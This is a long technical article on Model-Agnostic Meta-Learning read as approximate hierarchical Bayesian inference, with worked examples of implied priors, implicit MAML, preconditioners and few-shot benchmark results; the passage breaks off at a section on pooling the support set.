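# Optimisation-based meta-learning as approximate Bayesian inference: MAML, semi-amortised inference and few-shot learning

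## Few-shot learning, MAML and latent-variable models

In meta-learning, a model trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from very little data. Ordinary training fits one set of parameters to one large dataset, whereas meta-learning adapts the model to a handful of examples from each task and adjusts what those adaptations share across tasks, such as the initial parameter values. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, the best-known meta-learning method that adapts by gradient descent.

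Statisticians have long used hierarchical Bayesian models to handle many small, related datasets. These models assume that each dataset has its own hidden parameters, drawn from a common distribution that can be estimated from all the datasets together. Inference here means working out one dataset's hidden parameters from its few observations. In 2018 several research groups argued that MAML's adaptation to a task approximates this kind of inference. The claim is easy to overstate, and checking it requires examining both the algorithm as it runs and the probability model it supposedly approximates.

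### A 5-way, 1-shot task

Suppose a classifier has to sort photographs into five kinds of animal that were not in its training data, given one labelled photograph of each. This is 5-way, 1-shot classification, where "way" is the number of classes and "shot" is the number of labelled examples per class. The classifier adapts using the five labelled photographs, called the support set. The experimenter then scores it on other labelled photographs of the same five animals, called the query set. Random guessing would classify 20% of the query set correctly on average.

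Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, trained networks on a stream of few-shot tasks, which they called episodes, so that training conditions would match test conditions. For each episode they sampled a few classes, drew a support set and a separate batch of images from those classes, and updated the network to reduce its error on the batch given the support set. They also assembled miniImageNet, a set of 60,000 small colour images in 100 classes, which became a standard benchmark.

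Finn and colleagues used a version of miniImageNet with 64 classes for training, 12 for validation and 24 for testing. They took 15 query images per class, so a five-class, 1-shot training episode held 5 support images and 75 query images. The 64 training classes yield about 7.6 million different sets of five for episodes, but a learner that has to estimate how classes vary still has only 64 classes to estimate it from.

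The data are therefore split between tasks and again within each task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) bases its formal set-up on these two splits. Meta-training uses the adapted models' query losses to adjust the shared knowledge, while meta-testing freezes that knowledge and changes only the task-level parameters.

### The MAML algorithm

Write θ for the shared parameters and φᵢ for the parameters adapted to task i. Sᵢ and Qᵢ are the task's support and query sets, and L(φ; D) is the loss of a model with parameters φ on data D. (Papers differ in their letters; some use φ for the starting point and ψ for the task parameters.) MAML repeats four steps:

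1. Sample a batch of tasks.
2. For each task, start at θ and take a gradient step on the support set: φᵢ = θ − α ∇L(θ; Sᵢ).
3. Compute the loss of the adapted parameters on the query set, L(φᵢ; Qᵢ).
4. Change θ so as to reduce the sum of those query losses: θ ← θ − β ∇θ Σᵢ L(φᵢ; Qᵢ).

Step 2 is the inner loop and step 4 is the outer loop, with step sizes α and β respectively. Only the inner loop runs for a new task at test time. It can have several steps. On miniImageNet, Finn and colleagues used five steps of size 0.01 in training and ten at test time.

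The outer gradient is the unusual part. The query loss depends on θ only through φᵢ, and φᵢ itself contains a gradient taken at θ, so the outer loop has to differentiate through a gradient. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, write out the chain rule, which for one inner step gives

∇θ L(φᵢ; Qᵢ) = (I − αHᵢ) ∇L(φᵢ; Qᵢ)

where I is the identity matrix and Hᵢ the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at θ. Several inner steps produce a product of such factors. An implementation need not build Hᵢ, since an extra backward pass through the network supplies the product it needs, but that pass costs time.

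First-order MAML leaves out the factor and uses only ∇L(φᵢ; Qᵢ). It still takes the gradient at the adapted parameters φᵢ, which distinguishes it from training one model on all the tasks at once.

### One update by hand

Take the model y = φx, with a single slope φ to learn, and the loss ½(y − φx)² per point. Let θ = 1, α = 0.25 and β = 0.1. The task has a true slope of 3, one support point (x = 1, y = 3) and one query point (x = 2, y = 6).

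At θ = 1 the model predicts 1 for the support point, the error is 2, and the gradient is −2. The inner step gives φ = 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. On the query point this predicts 3 instead of 6, so the loss is 4.5 and the gradient with respect to φ is −3 × 2 = −6. The second derivative of the support loss is x² = 1, so the factor is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the full outer gradient is −4.5. MAML moves θ from 1 to 1.45. From there, the inner step reaches φ = 1.84, and the query loss falls from 4.5 to about 2.7. First-order MAML would have used −6 and moved θ to 1.6.

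With one task, full and first-order MAML differ only in the length of the step. Suppose there is also a second task, with support point (2, 4) and a noisy query point (1, 3). From any θ, its inner step lands on φ = 2, which fits the support point exactly, because the factor is 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0. The task therefore adds nothing to the full MAML gradient, since changing θ cannot reduce the query error. First-order MAML ignores the factor and still adds a gradient of −1. Over the two tasks it moves θ to 1.7, while full MAML stays at 1.45. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the bias from ignoring the factor as irreducible.

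On real images the bias did little harm. In the 5-way, 1-shot test on miniImageNet, Finn and colleagues measured 48.70% accuracy for full MAML and 48.07% for the first-order version, with 95% intervals of nearly ±2 points. With five shots the figures were 63.11% and 63.15%. Leaving out the second derivatives sped up the network computation by roughly a third. As a partial explanation, they point out that ReLU networks are locally almost linear, so second derivatives may be close to zero. Near-linearity cannot fully explain the result, because the squared loss adds curvature even when the model is linear. The toy model above is exactly linear, yet its factor was 0.75 in one task and 0 in the other. The small step size probably matters as much, since with α = 0.01 a single factor stays near 1 in every direction whose curvature is far below 100.

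Nichol and colleagues give a further reason by expanding the gradients of full and first-order MAML for small α, with one inner step. Both expansions contain the same two terms. The first lowers the average loss over tasks. The second aligns gradients from different batches of the same task, so that a step on one batch also helps on the other. This second term has weight 2α in full MAML and α in first-order MAML, so the first-order approximation weakens the term that favours fast learning but does not remove it.

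### The hierarchical model

The inner step in the hand calculation can also be written as φ = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3, a weighted average of the starting point, 1, and the slope that fits the support point alone, 3. A Bayesian estimate of the slope with a prior centred on 1 has the same form.

In the hierarchical model, each task i has its own parameters φᵢ, drawn from a distribution p(φ | θ) whose shape is determined by θ. All of the task's data, both support and query, are then drawn from p(D | φᵢ). Since φᵢ is not observed, it is a latent variable. The support set is informative about the query set because the same φᵢ produced both.

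The shared parameters θ and the task parameters are usually treated differently. *Meta-Learning Probabilistic Inference for Prediction* (Gordon, Bronskill and colleagues, 2018) uses a single best value of θ, on the grounds that the data from all tasks together determine it closely. It keeps a distribution over the task parameters, since only a few examples constrain them.

The remaining terms are easiest to define using the same example. Suppose the slope has a normal prior with mean θ = 1 and variance 1, the noise in y has variance 3, and the support set S is the single point (1, 3).

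The prior is the distribution of a task's parameters before any data from that task:

p(φ | θ)

The posterior is their distribution after the support set has come in:

p(φ | S, θ) = p(S | φ) p(φ | θ) / p(S | θ)

In the example it is normal with mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. The MAP estimate (for maximum a posteriori) is the single value at which the posterior peaks:

φ_MAP = argmax over φ of [log p(S | φ) + log p(φ | θ)]

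Here that is 1.5, which matches the result of the gradient step because the variances are 1 and 3. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) argue in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* that, in linear regression, stopping gradient descent early always gives a MAP estimate under some Gaussian prior.

The marginal likelihood is the probability of a task's data under θ, averaged over all the task parameters that θ allows:

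p(D | θ) = ∫ p(D | φ) p(φ | θ) dφ

Before any observation, the example model expects y at x = 1 to have mean 1 and variance 4, of which 1 comes from not knowing the slope and 3 from noise. The posterior predictive does the same averaging for a new point (x\*, y\*), with the posterior in place of the prior:

p(y\* | x\*, S, θ) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, φ) p(φ | S, θ) dφ

At x\* = 2, the posterior predictive distribution has mean 3 and variance 6. Plugging in only the MAP estimate, φ = 1.5, gives the same mean but a variance of 3, half what it should be. A method that computes one φ per task risks understating uncertainty in this way, and accuracy alone may not reveal the problem.

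Empirical Bayes means choosing the prior itself from the data of many tasks, usually by maximising the product of their marginal likelihoods:

θ̂ = argmax over θ of Σᵢ log p(Dᵢ | θ)

For a neural network the integral inside p(Dᵢ | θ) is out of reach, and this is where the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, comes in. For any distribution q(φ) that one cares to try,

log p(D | θ) ≥ E_q[log p(D | φ)] − KL(q(φ) ‖ p(φ | θ))

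The first term on the right is the average fit to the data under q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a non-negative measure of how far q is from the prior. Variational inference maximises this bound instead of the marginal likelihood, as the review *Variational Inference* (2016) explains. The shortfall equals the divergence between q and the true posterior. It is zero if q can match the posterior, but *Indirect Variational Inference* (2026) notes that it may be large when q is restricted to a family such as Gaussians. Amortised inference trains one network to produce q for any dataset.

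### Two lines of work that met in 2018

This probability theory predates MAML. Heskes (1998), in *Solving a Huge Number of Similar Tasks*, addressed many prediction problems, each with a high risk of overfitting. Heskes used one neural network with a hidden layer shared by all tasks, gave each task its own output weights, and put a common prior on the tasks, estimating its settings from the data. The research group SNN Nijmegen describes an application of the idea to newspaper sales, with one task for each outlet. Heskes (2000) named the approach in the title *Empirical Bayes for Learning to Learn*. Bakker and Heskes (2003), in *Task Clustering and Gating for Bayesian Multitask Learning*, connected it to the mixed-effects models of statistics, where fixed effects (θ in MAML) are the same for every group and random effects (φ) vary from group to group.

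In 2003, Fei-Fei, Fergus and Perona used a similar approach in computer vision in *A Bayesian Approach to Unsupervised One-Shot Learning of Object Categories*, working with images of faces, motorcycles, aeroplanes and spotted cats. They fitted models of three categories to hundreds of images, turned the fitted parameters into a prior, and learned the fourth category from one to five images by variational inference. Maximum likelihood, which has no prior, failed to converge when given a single image, and the prior alone could not recognise the new category. They acknowledged that three categories are very few from which to estimate a prior. The models were also small and hand-designed.

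Deep meta-learning developed separately from this work. In 2018, Nichol and colleagues still presented it as an alternative to Bayesian inference, one that optimises a fast learner directly because emulating the inference may be intractable. Grant and colleagues connected the two by replacing the integral over φ in the hierarchical model's marginal likelihood with one value per task, which MAML's inner loop computes. *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2018) expresses the same idea by giving MAML a posterior with all its mass on a single point. *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Finn, Xu and Levine, 2018) also treats MAML as approximate MAP inference, and extends the model so that θ too has a distribution. This interpretation is now standard, and *NPBoost* (2026) repeats it in its background section.

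### Four questions to put to a meta-learner

Calling a meta-learning method "Bayesian" is not very informative unless one also specifies the model. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) describes the line between meta-learning and posterior inference as blurry, because any amortised method for inferring posteriors can count as meta-learning.

In MAML, the latent variable φ contains every weight in the network, so it has as many dimensions as θ. In the image classifier of Gordon and colleagues, φ contains only the weights of the last layer, and the feature extractor below it is part of θ. That model can therefore represent uncertainty about the task only in the last layer's weights.

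Some methods specify a prior explicitly. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026), for instance, starts from a prior that keeps each task's parameters close to the shared ones. MAML does not specify a prior, and an experiment by Finn and colleagues is evidence against interpreting θ as the average of the tasks' ideal parameters. They trained 500 separate networks on 500 sine waves, averaged the weights, and fine-tuned the average on five points from a new wave. After one gradient step, the mean squared error was between 2.91 and 7.18, depending on the regularisation, compared with 0.67 from MAML's starting point. Any prior MAML has learned is therefore for use with a particular inner loop and does not summarise where separately trained networks end up.

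The learner may compute φ by taking gradient steps, running the support set once through a network, or refining a network's output. A description of the method should also specify whether it produces a point estimate or a distribution, since the example above lost half its predictive variance at this stage.

And what does the outer loop maximise? Grant and colleagues describe MAML's objective as an approximate marginal likelihood. But MAML adapts on the support set and collects its loss only on the query set, and the quantity that corresponds to this is the predictive probability of the query set:

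log p(Q | S, θ) = log p(S, Q | θ) − log p(S | θ)

Maximising the left-hand side favours a θ that gives good predictions after conditioning on the support set. Maximising the first term on the right, the marginal likelihood of all the data, also favours a θ that makes the support set itself probable under the prior. The two objectives can lead to different priors, especially when the assumed model is wrong. Gordon and colleagues note that the split into support and query sets follows directly from training for a good posterior predictive, but not from the MAP account of MAML.

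## Finding the prior implied by MAML's gradient steps

MAML specifies no prior, so calling its adaptation Bayesian requires finding a prior that would have led to the same parameters. When the support loss is quadratic, this can be done exactly, using a result that Grant and colleagues took from numerical linear algebra. In *Equivalence of regularization and truncated iteration*, a paper on image reconstruction, Fleming (1990) proved that stopping an iterative solver after a fixed number of steps gives the same solution as solving a penalised problem exactly. In *Equivalence of regularization and truncated iteration for general ill-posed problems*, Santos (1996) extended the proof to systems whose equations are partly redundant. The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on MAML's starting point, but the prior's width depends on the task, which limits how far the Bayesian account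 of MAML goes.

### From gradient steps to a Gaussian

Take a single parameter and a support loss ½λ(φ − φ\*)², where φ\* is the optimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λ(φ − φ\*), so each step of size α multiplies the distance to the optimum by 1 − αλ. After k steps from θ,

φₖ = φ\* + (1 − αλ)^k (θ − φ\*)

The starting point keeps a weight of (1 − αλ)^k in the result, and the optimum has the rest.

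Now treat the loss as a negative log-likelihood and add a Gaussian prior with mean θ and variance q. The MAP estimate minimises ½λ(φ − φ\*)² + (φ − θ)²/(2q). Setting the derivative to zero gives

φ_MAP = φ\* + (θ − φ\*) / (1 + λq)

so here the starting point keeps a weight of 1/(1 + λq). The two estimates agree when the weights do:

q = ((1 − αλ)^(−k) − 1) / λ

For 0 < αλ < 1, this variance is positive and finite for any number of steps. At αλ = 1, a single step reaches the optimum, so q is infinite and the prior is flat. For 1 < αλ < 2, the steps overshoot, and after an odd number of steps the initialisation has a negative weight, which no Gaussian prior can produce. For αλ > 2, gradient descent diverges.

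The hand calculation in the previous section used one step with α = 0.25 and λ = 1, which gives q = 1/3, and a noise variance of 3. The squared loss omits the noise variance, so q is the prior variance divided by the noise variance. The prior variance is therefore 3 × 1/3 = 1, which matches the value used in that calculation.

Gradient steps therefore fix only the ratio of prior variance to noise variance. If both were ten times larger, the MAP estimate would still be 1.5, but the posterior variance would rise from 0.75 to 7.5. Knowing the implied prior only up to this ratio does not determine how uncertain the learner should be.

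With many parameters, the same argument applies separately along each principal direction of the curvature matrix H. In matrix form the covariance of the implied prior is

Q = ((I − αH)^(−k) − I) H^(−1)

when H is invertible. Grant and colleagues print an equivalent formula, but an implementer should check two details. Their gradient of the squared error lacks a factor of 2, which a loss with ½ in front would put right. They also define the step-size matrix B in the formula through an inverse, whereas for plain gradient descent the formula is correct only if B equals α.

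### A prior that depends on the task's inputs

A prior should describe the family of tasks before any data from the new task arrive. But the formula for q contains λ, which in linear regression comes from the task's own support inputs. With α = 0.1 and k = 5, q is 0.69 at λ = 1 and 6.2 at λ = 5 (author's own calculation).

The previous section's two-task example shows the same effect within one training batch, where both tasks used the same θ and α. The first task's support point was at x = 1, and MAML's step matched a prior variance of 1. The second task's support point was at x = 2, so λ was 4 and αλ was 1, which corresponds to a flat prior.

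The implied prior variance grows with the curvature, so MAML moves away from its starting point too quickly in directions that the data determine well. At λ = 5, the starting point would have a weight of 0.22 under a fixed prior with q = 0.69, but it has a weight of only 0.03 after five gradient steps.

Statisticians sometimes use priors that depend on the inputs, such as Zellner's g-prior for regression, so this dependence alone does not rule out the interpretation. But in ordinary Bayesian updating, learning from two points in sequence gives the same posterior as learning from both at once, and this no longer holds if each new support point also changes the prior.

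For small αλ the formula reduces to q ≈ αk, so the implied variance is proportional to the number of inner-loop steps, k. Finn and colleagues used five steps in training and ten at test time on miniImageNet, which doubled the implied variance in weakly curved directions from 0.05 to 0.10, although the learned θ stayed the same.

Gradient descent never moves the parameters in directions where the support-set loss has no curvature. Linear regression on five points has at most five directions with curvature, however many parameters the model has. *Meta-Prior* (2023) proves a corresponding result for reconstructing signals from incomplete linear measurements. The learned starting point alone determines the solution in the directions that the measurements miss, so no number of inner steps can correct a poor start there.

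### Changing the number of shots

The dependence on λ matters in practice when someone trains a learner with one number of shots and uses it with another. Suppose a task has N support points, all at x = 1, and the prior and the noise both have variance 1. Exact Bayesian inference then gives the starting point a weight of 1/(1 + N), which falls as N grows.

MAML's behaviour depends on whether its support loss is a mean or a sum. Grant and colleagues write the inner step with a mean, so λ = 1 for every N, while Gordon and colleagues use a sum, so λ = N. The table gives the weight on the starting point after five steps (author's own calculation).

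| Support points | Exact Bayes | Mean loss, α = 0.1 | Mean loss, α = 0.3 | Summed loss, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.17 | −1 |

With a mean loss and α = 0.1, the starting value keeps a weight of 0.59 whether there is one example or twenty. This is close to optimal for one example. With 20 examples, the expected squared error of the adapted slope is 0.36, compared with 0.05 for exact Bayes, because the starting value still has a large weight when there is enough data to estimate the slope accurately.

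Raising α to 0.3 gives the right weight at five shots but the wrong one at one and twenty. No other step size does better, since a constant can equal 1/(1 + N) at only one value of N. With a summed loss, the weight changes with N, but too strongly. At 20 points αλ reaches 2, and the estimate alternates between θ and its mirror image across the optimum. If the step size is small enough to avoid overshooting, a summed loss can also match Bayes at no more than one positive N. At a match, the logarithm of (1 + N)(1 − αN)^k must be zero. This logarithm is concave in N and zero at N = 0, so it can return to zero only once.

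In this model, the step size that minimises the expected query loss is exactly the one that gives the initialisation its Bayesian weight, so the outer loop can find it for the shot it trains on. A MAML learner with a tuned step size may therefore look perfectly Bayesian on a benchmark that trains and tests at the same shot. To keep the match at other shots with a mean loss and α = 0.1, the number of steps would have to grow with the number of points N, from about 7 at N = 1 to 17 at N = 5 and 29 at N = 20. Even this works only for a single curvature, while the loss of a real model curves by different amounts in different directions.

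### Is MAML empirical Bayes?

Grant and colleagues conclude that, when the model is linear and the loss is squared error, MAML performs empirical Bayes exactly, using a MAP estimate for each task's parameters. The inner-loop part of this claim holds, though the prior varies from task to task, but the outer-loop part needs more careful treatment.

As the previous section showed, the log marginal likelihood of a task's data is the sum of a support term, log p(S | θ), and a query term, log p(Q | S, θ). MAML's outer loop leaves out the support term and uses a plug-in approximation to the query term. The exact query term is log ∫ p(Q | φ) p(φ | S, θ) dφ, where the integral is over the task parameters φ. MAML replaces it with log p(Q | φ̂), where φ̂ is the output of the inner loop.

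The running example shows the size of both changes. It has θ = 1, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 3, a support point (1, 3) and a query point (2, 6). The support term is −2.11 and the exact query term is −2.56, so the log marginal likelihood is −4.68. MAML's plug-in value is −2.97.

The gradients with respect to θ matter more for training. The support term has a gradient of 0.5 and the exact query term 0.75, for a total of 1.25. The plug-in query term has a gradient of 1.5, twice that of the exact term (author's own calculation), because plugging in a single slope halves the predictive variance and makes the query error appear twice as informative as it is. When tasks differ in how much their support sets reveal, this gives too much influence to the tasks with the least informative support sets.

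Scoring φ̂ on the support set as well would not repair the objective, and would make it worse if the outer loop also tunes the step size. The value of φ that fits the support set best ignores θ, so the outer loop would set αλ = 1, which implies a flat prior. The true marginal likelihood penalises a very wide prior because it spreads its probability over many slopes that fit badly. Plugging in a point estimate loses this penalty, though LLAMA, Grant and colleagues' own extension of MAML, restores part of it with a curvature term. In MAML, the held-out query set protects against overfitting instead.

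This explains Gordon and colleagues' remark that the support/query split does not follow from the MAP interpretation. They instead treat MAML's update as a semi-amortised point estimate, in which tasks share only a starting point and a learning rate, and each still needs its own optimisation. Training that estimate for accurate prediction leads directly to the split.

The outer loop also estimates less than empirical Bayes, which normally fits the whole prior, including its covariance. In standard MAML with a linear model, the outer loop learns only the prior's mean, while the covariance follows from α, k and the support inputs. MAML is better described as training the mean of a task-dependent Gaussian prior so that plug-in predictions are accurate on held-out data.

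### What carries over to neural networks

Grant and colleagues do not claim exact equivalence for neural networks, whose loss is not quadratic. They describe the adapted parameters as a mode of an "implicit posterior" that early stopping helps to define, and say that these parameters need not be the global peak of any posterior. Zhang, Mountain and colleagues (2026) restate the result as an approximation in *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation*, under a second-order expansion of the support loss.

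One exact statement does survive. Zhang, Li and Giannakis (2025), in *Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning*, write a gradient step as the minimiser of

(linear approximation of the loss at θ) + ‖φ − θ‖² / (2α)

This holds for any differentiable loss. A single gradient step is therefore a MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior of variance α, if the likelihood is replaced with its linear approximation at θ. In the running example this prior has variance 0.25, in units of the noise variance, while the quadratic calculation gave 1/3. Both describe the same step from 1 to 1.5, so the implied prior depends on the likelihood paired with it and not only on the algorithm. With several steps, each has a prior of this kind, centred on θ for the first step and on the previous step's result for later ones.

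It is also too easy to find some Gaussian prior that fits a given result. Suppose an inner loop has moved a network from θ to φₖ. For φₖ to be a stationary point of a posterior whose prior has mean θ and covariance Q, the prior's pull back towards θ must balance the remaining gradient:

Q^(−1) (φₖ − θ) = −∇L(φₖ; S)

A suitable Q exists whenever the remaining downhill direction makes an angle of less than 90° with the displacement so far. A short descent that has not yet overshot will usually meet this condition, so we learn little from finding a Gaussian prior that matches MAML's output on one task. A stricter test would fix one prior in advance and check whether it predicts the adapted parameters on many tasks.

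In a neural network, unlike in linear regression, the curvature of the loss at θ depends on θ. The outer loop's choice of starting point therefore also affects how far gradient steps move in each direction, and so the shape of the implied prior. This may be part of why MAML works with a single scalar step size.

Another option is to change the model so that the Gaussian calculation is exact. *Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning for Multimodal Task Distributions* (2022) does this by performing Bayesian inference on a linearised network. Its method, UnLiMiTD, outperformed standard baselines in most comparisons, especially with little data.

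### Implicit MAML

Instead of inferring a prior from the stopping time, one can write it into the inner problem. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, define the adapted parameters as

φᵢ = argmin over φ of [L(φ; Sᵢ) + (γ/2) ‖φ − θ‖²]

The added term is a proximal penalty that keeps the solution near θ. Up to a constant, it is also the negative log of a Gaussian prior with mean θ and variance 1/γ in every direction. This prior is the same for every task.

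The proximal penalty was meant to solve two practical problems with MAML. First, as the inner loop lengthens, the weight (1 − αλ)^k on the starting point θ shrinks, and the outer gradient shrinks with it. With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, the weight is about 0.00003 after 100 steps, so the outer loop gets almost no gradient to train on. Second, MAML has to store the whole path of the inner loop to differentiate through it. With the proximal penalty, the result depends on θ however long the inner loop runs.

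The outer gradient comes from the condition that φᵢ satisfies at the minimum, ∇L(φᵢ; Sᵢ) + γ(φᵢ − θ) = 0. If θ moves a little, φᵢ must move so that the equation still holds. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

dφᵢ/dθ = (I + Hᵢ/γ)^(−1)

where Hᵢ is the curvature of the support loss at φᵢ. Along a direction of curvature λ this equals 1/(1 + λ/γ), which is the Bayesian weight on the starting point with q = 1/γ. The path to φᵢ does not appear in the formula, so any solver will do, including one that nobody could differentiate through. An implementation does not need to invert the matrix either. Rajeswaran and colleagues used five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, each with one Hessian-vector product.

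On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, MAML filled a 12 GB graphics card at about 16 inner steps in the 20-way, 5-shot setting, while implicit MAML's memory use stayed constant. In the 20-way, 1-shot test, MAML reached 95.8% accuracy and its first-order version 89.4%. Implicit MAML reached 94.5% with gradient descent in the inner loop and 96.2% with a second-order solver. On 5-way, 1-shot miniImageNet, the two versions of implicit MAML scored 48.96% and 49.30% and MAML scored 48.70%, with intervals of nearly ±2 points.

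A fixed isotropic prior thus did about as well as MAML's task-dependent one. But each test kept the number of shots constant, and the two priors differ most when that number changes, so the difference between them may still matter.

An explicit prior accounts correctly for the number of shots, N, only if its strength γ is scaled to match the loss. With unit curvature per point and a summed support loss, the initialisation keeps a weight of γ/(γ + N), which equals the Bayesian value for every N when γ is the ratio of noise variance to prior variance. With a mean loss, the weight is γ/(γ + 1), which does not depend on N, as in MAML. Dividing γ by N corrects this.

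The gradient formula also assumes that the inner optimisation has reached its minimum. In the experiments, the gradient-descent version took 16 or 25 steps on Omniglot and 10 on miniImageNet, so early stopping may still have added some pull towards θ. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the outer gradient can be controlled, and in a linear regression test it vanished with five conjugate gradient iterations. In their 2026 paper on binomial estimates, Zhang and colleagues describe implicit MAML as numerically less stable than first-order or truncated methods and report that ordinary backpropagation has become more common in practice.

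### Learned step sizes and preconditioners

An isotropic prior treats every weight in a network alike. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest replacing the scalar γ with a learned vector or matrix. Other methods keep MAML's early stopping but replace the step size α with a learned matrix P, called a preconditioner, so the inner step becomes φ ← φ − P∇L(φ; S). Meta-SGD learns one step size per parameter, which makes P diagonal. Meta-curvature learns a block-diagonal P, so parameters within a block can influence one another's updates.

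Zhang, Sadeghi and Giannakis (2024), in *Meta-Learning Universal Priors Using Non-Injective Change of Variables*, classify these as methods with a diagonal and a block-diagonal Gaussian prior. On a quadratic loss one can check how well this fits. For a single step, the same algebra as before gives

Q^(−1) = P^(−1) − H

When the steps are small compared with the curvature, Q is close to P after one step and to kP after k steps. A learned preconditioner therefore acts approximately as a prior covariance. The approximation fails in strongly curved directions, where Q also depends on the task's own H.

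A gradient step with a non-diagonal P can move a parameter whose own gradient is zero, which plain gradient descent cannot do. Suppose two parameters each have a prior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. One observation with noise variance 1 lies 2 above the predicted value of the first parameter, and there are no data on the second. Exact inference raises the first by 1 and the second by 0.8. Plain gradient descent leaves the second unchanged, but a step with P = 0.5 × [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] gives both changes exactly (author's own calculation). Grant and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they proposed learning P to put information about all tasks into the prior's covariance.

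In optimisation, researchers also describe the preconditioner P as a way to capture the curvature of the loss so that descent converges faster, which is hard to reconcile with the account above. The paper on mirror descent by Zhang and colleagues takes this view. The ideal choice would then be P = H^(−1), which is Newton's method. It reaches the support-set optimum in one step and corresponds to a flat prior, so a preconditioner that captured the curvature of the support loss perfectly would discard everything learned from other tasks except what P itself contains.

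Solving the equation above for P gives P = (Q^(−1) + H)^(−1), the posterior covariance. A Bayesian learner would therefore need a preconditioner that combines the prior with the curvature and changes with every support set. A preconditioner shared by all tasks can only be a compromise between their posterior covariances, so if learning one improves accuracy, the gain may come from a better prior, faster optimisation, or both.

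### Priors other than a Gaussian

Researchers disagree about how much structure a prior over network weights needs. *Uncertainty in Multitask Transfer Learning* (2018) argues that a simple Gaussian is inadequate because the weights are numerous and have intricate correlations, so it learns a more flexible prior. But according to *Scalable Bayesian Meta-Learning through Generalized Implicit Gradients* (2023), researchers often choose Gaussians with diagonal covariance because there are so many weights. Others have tried Laplace priors, which favour sparse networks, and priors that freeze the feature extractor and leave only the last layer free. *Meta-Learning Priors Using Unrolled Proximal Networks* (Zhang and Giannakis, 2024) learns the prior from data.

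Training a network to produce the inner-loop updates is a risky way to obtain a richer prior, because the learned update rule could adapt well and still correspond to no prior. *What's in a Prior?* (Fang, 2023) points out that a general deep network need not be the proximal operator of any function, so there may be no penalty whose minimiser it computes. For inverse problems, Fang restricts the architecture so that a penalty always exists.

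MetaMiDA, the mirror-descent method of Zhang, Li and Giannakis, uses a similar restriction. It replaces the squared distance ‖φ − θ‖² in the gradient step with a learned distance, and keeps the network that defines it convex so that the distance remains valid. A single step then gives a MAP estimate under a non-Gaussian prior and a linearised likelihood, if the learned penalty corresponds to a proper density. On 1-shot miniImageNet, MetaMiDA scored 55.5% when trained and tested with one step, close to the 56.0% it scored with five.

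MetaNCoV, introduced in the paper on universal priors, defines the prior more directly. It draws a vector z from a standard Gaussian and passes it through a learned function f, so the distribution of the task parameters φ = f(z) can be lopsided or have several peaks. The inner loop starts from z = 0 and runs gradient descent on z with the Gaussian penalty ½‖z‖², while the outer loop trains f. The resulting density over φ generally has no closed form, but the algorithm never needs to evaluate it.

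This procedure finds the most probable z, which need not give the most probable φ. If f(z) = e^z, for example, the peak at z = 0 maps to φ = 1, while the density of φ peaks at about 0.37. The estimate is therefore MAP in the latent coordinates, and different coordinates would give a different estimate. Likewise, the starting point f(0) corresponds to the maximum of the prior over z, but not necessarily of the prior over φ.

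On 5-way miniImageNet, the published 1-shot accuracies rise as the priors become more flexible. The 5-shot accuracies follow a less regular pattern, with MetaMiDA slightly ahead of MetaNCoV. All the methods below use a convolutional network with four blocks.

| Method | Prior, or what stands in for it | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Gaussian that varies with the task | 48.7% | 63.1% |
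| Meta-SGD | Roughly diagonal Gaussian | 50.5% | 64.0% |
| Meta-curvature | Roughly block-diagonal Gaussian | 54.1% | 68.0% |
| MetaMiDA | Learned convex distance | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| Meta-SGD with MetaNCoV | Learned non-Gaussian prior | 59.1% | 71.5% |

The networks differ in width. For example, MetaNCoV uses 128 channels per block, whereas Grant and colleagues used 64 in their miniImageNet experiment. The ranking also does not hold on every dataset. On tieredImageNet, which is larger, Meta-SGD scored 50.9% at one shot and MAML scored 51.7%.

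Comparisons within one set-up are more informative. When Zhang and colleagues forced MetaNCoV's function f to be invertible, which limits the priors it can represent, 1-shot accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.7%, though the intervals (about ±1.5 points) overlap. They also added MetaNCoV to Meta-SGD and to meta-curvature, using the same pre-trained image features. An improvement that comes from a better prior should shrink as the number of shots grows. The gain did shrink in three of the four comparisons; for meta-curvature on miniImageNet, it fell from 2.2 points at one shot to 0.2 at five. But for Meta-SGD on tieredImageNet it rose from 0.6 points to 6.0, which a better prior alone does not readily explain.

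## Generating task parameters in one pass, as a point or a distribution

A gradient step applies the same rule to every task, and the previous section showed that no fixed step size can weight MAML's starting point correctly for more than one number of shots. A neural network that takes the whole support set as input and outputs the task parameters is not limited to that rule. Once trained on many tasks, it can handle a new one with a single forward pass and no optimisation.

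This is amortised inference at the level of datasets. In its older use, the term meant using a network to map one observation, such as an image, to a distribution over the latent variables behind it. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) covers methods that take a task's whole dataset as input and sorts them by what they infer. Parametric methods infer every parameter of a known likelihood, while explicit methods also learn the likelihood and infer only some latent variables. Implicit methods, such as prior-fitted networks, predict without producing φ.

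### Pooling the support set

The posterior does not depend on the order of the support examples. To guarantee that a network has the same property, designers usually encode each example separately, pool the encodings with a sum or a mean, and pass the result through a second network.

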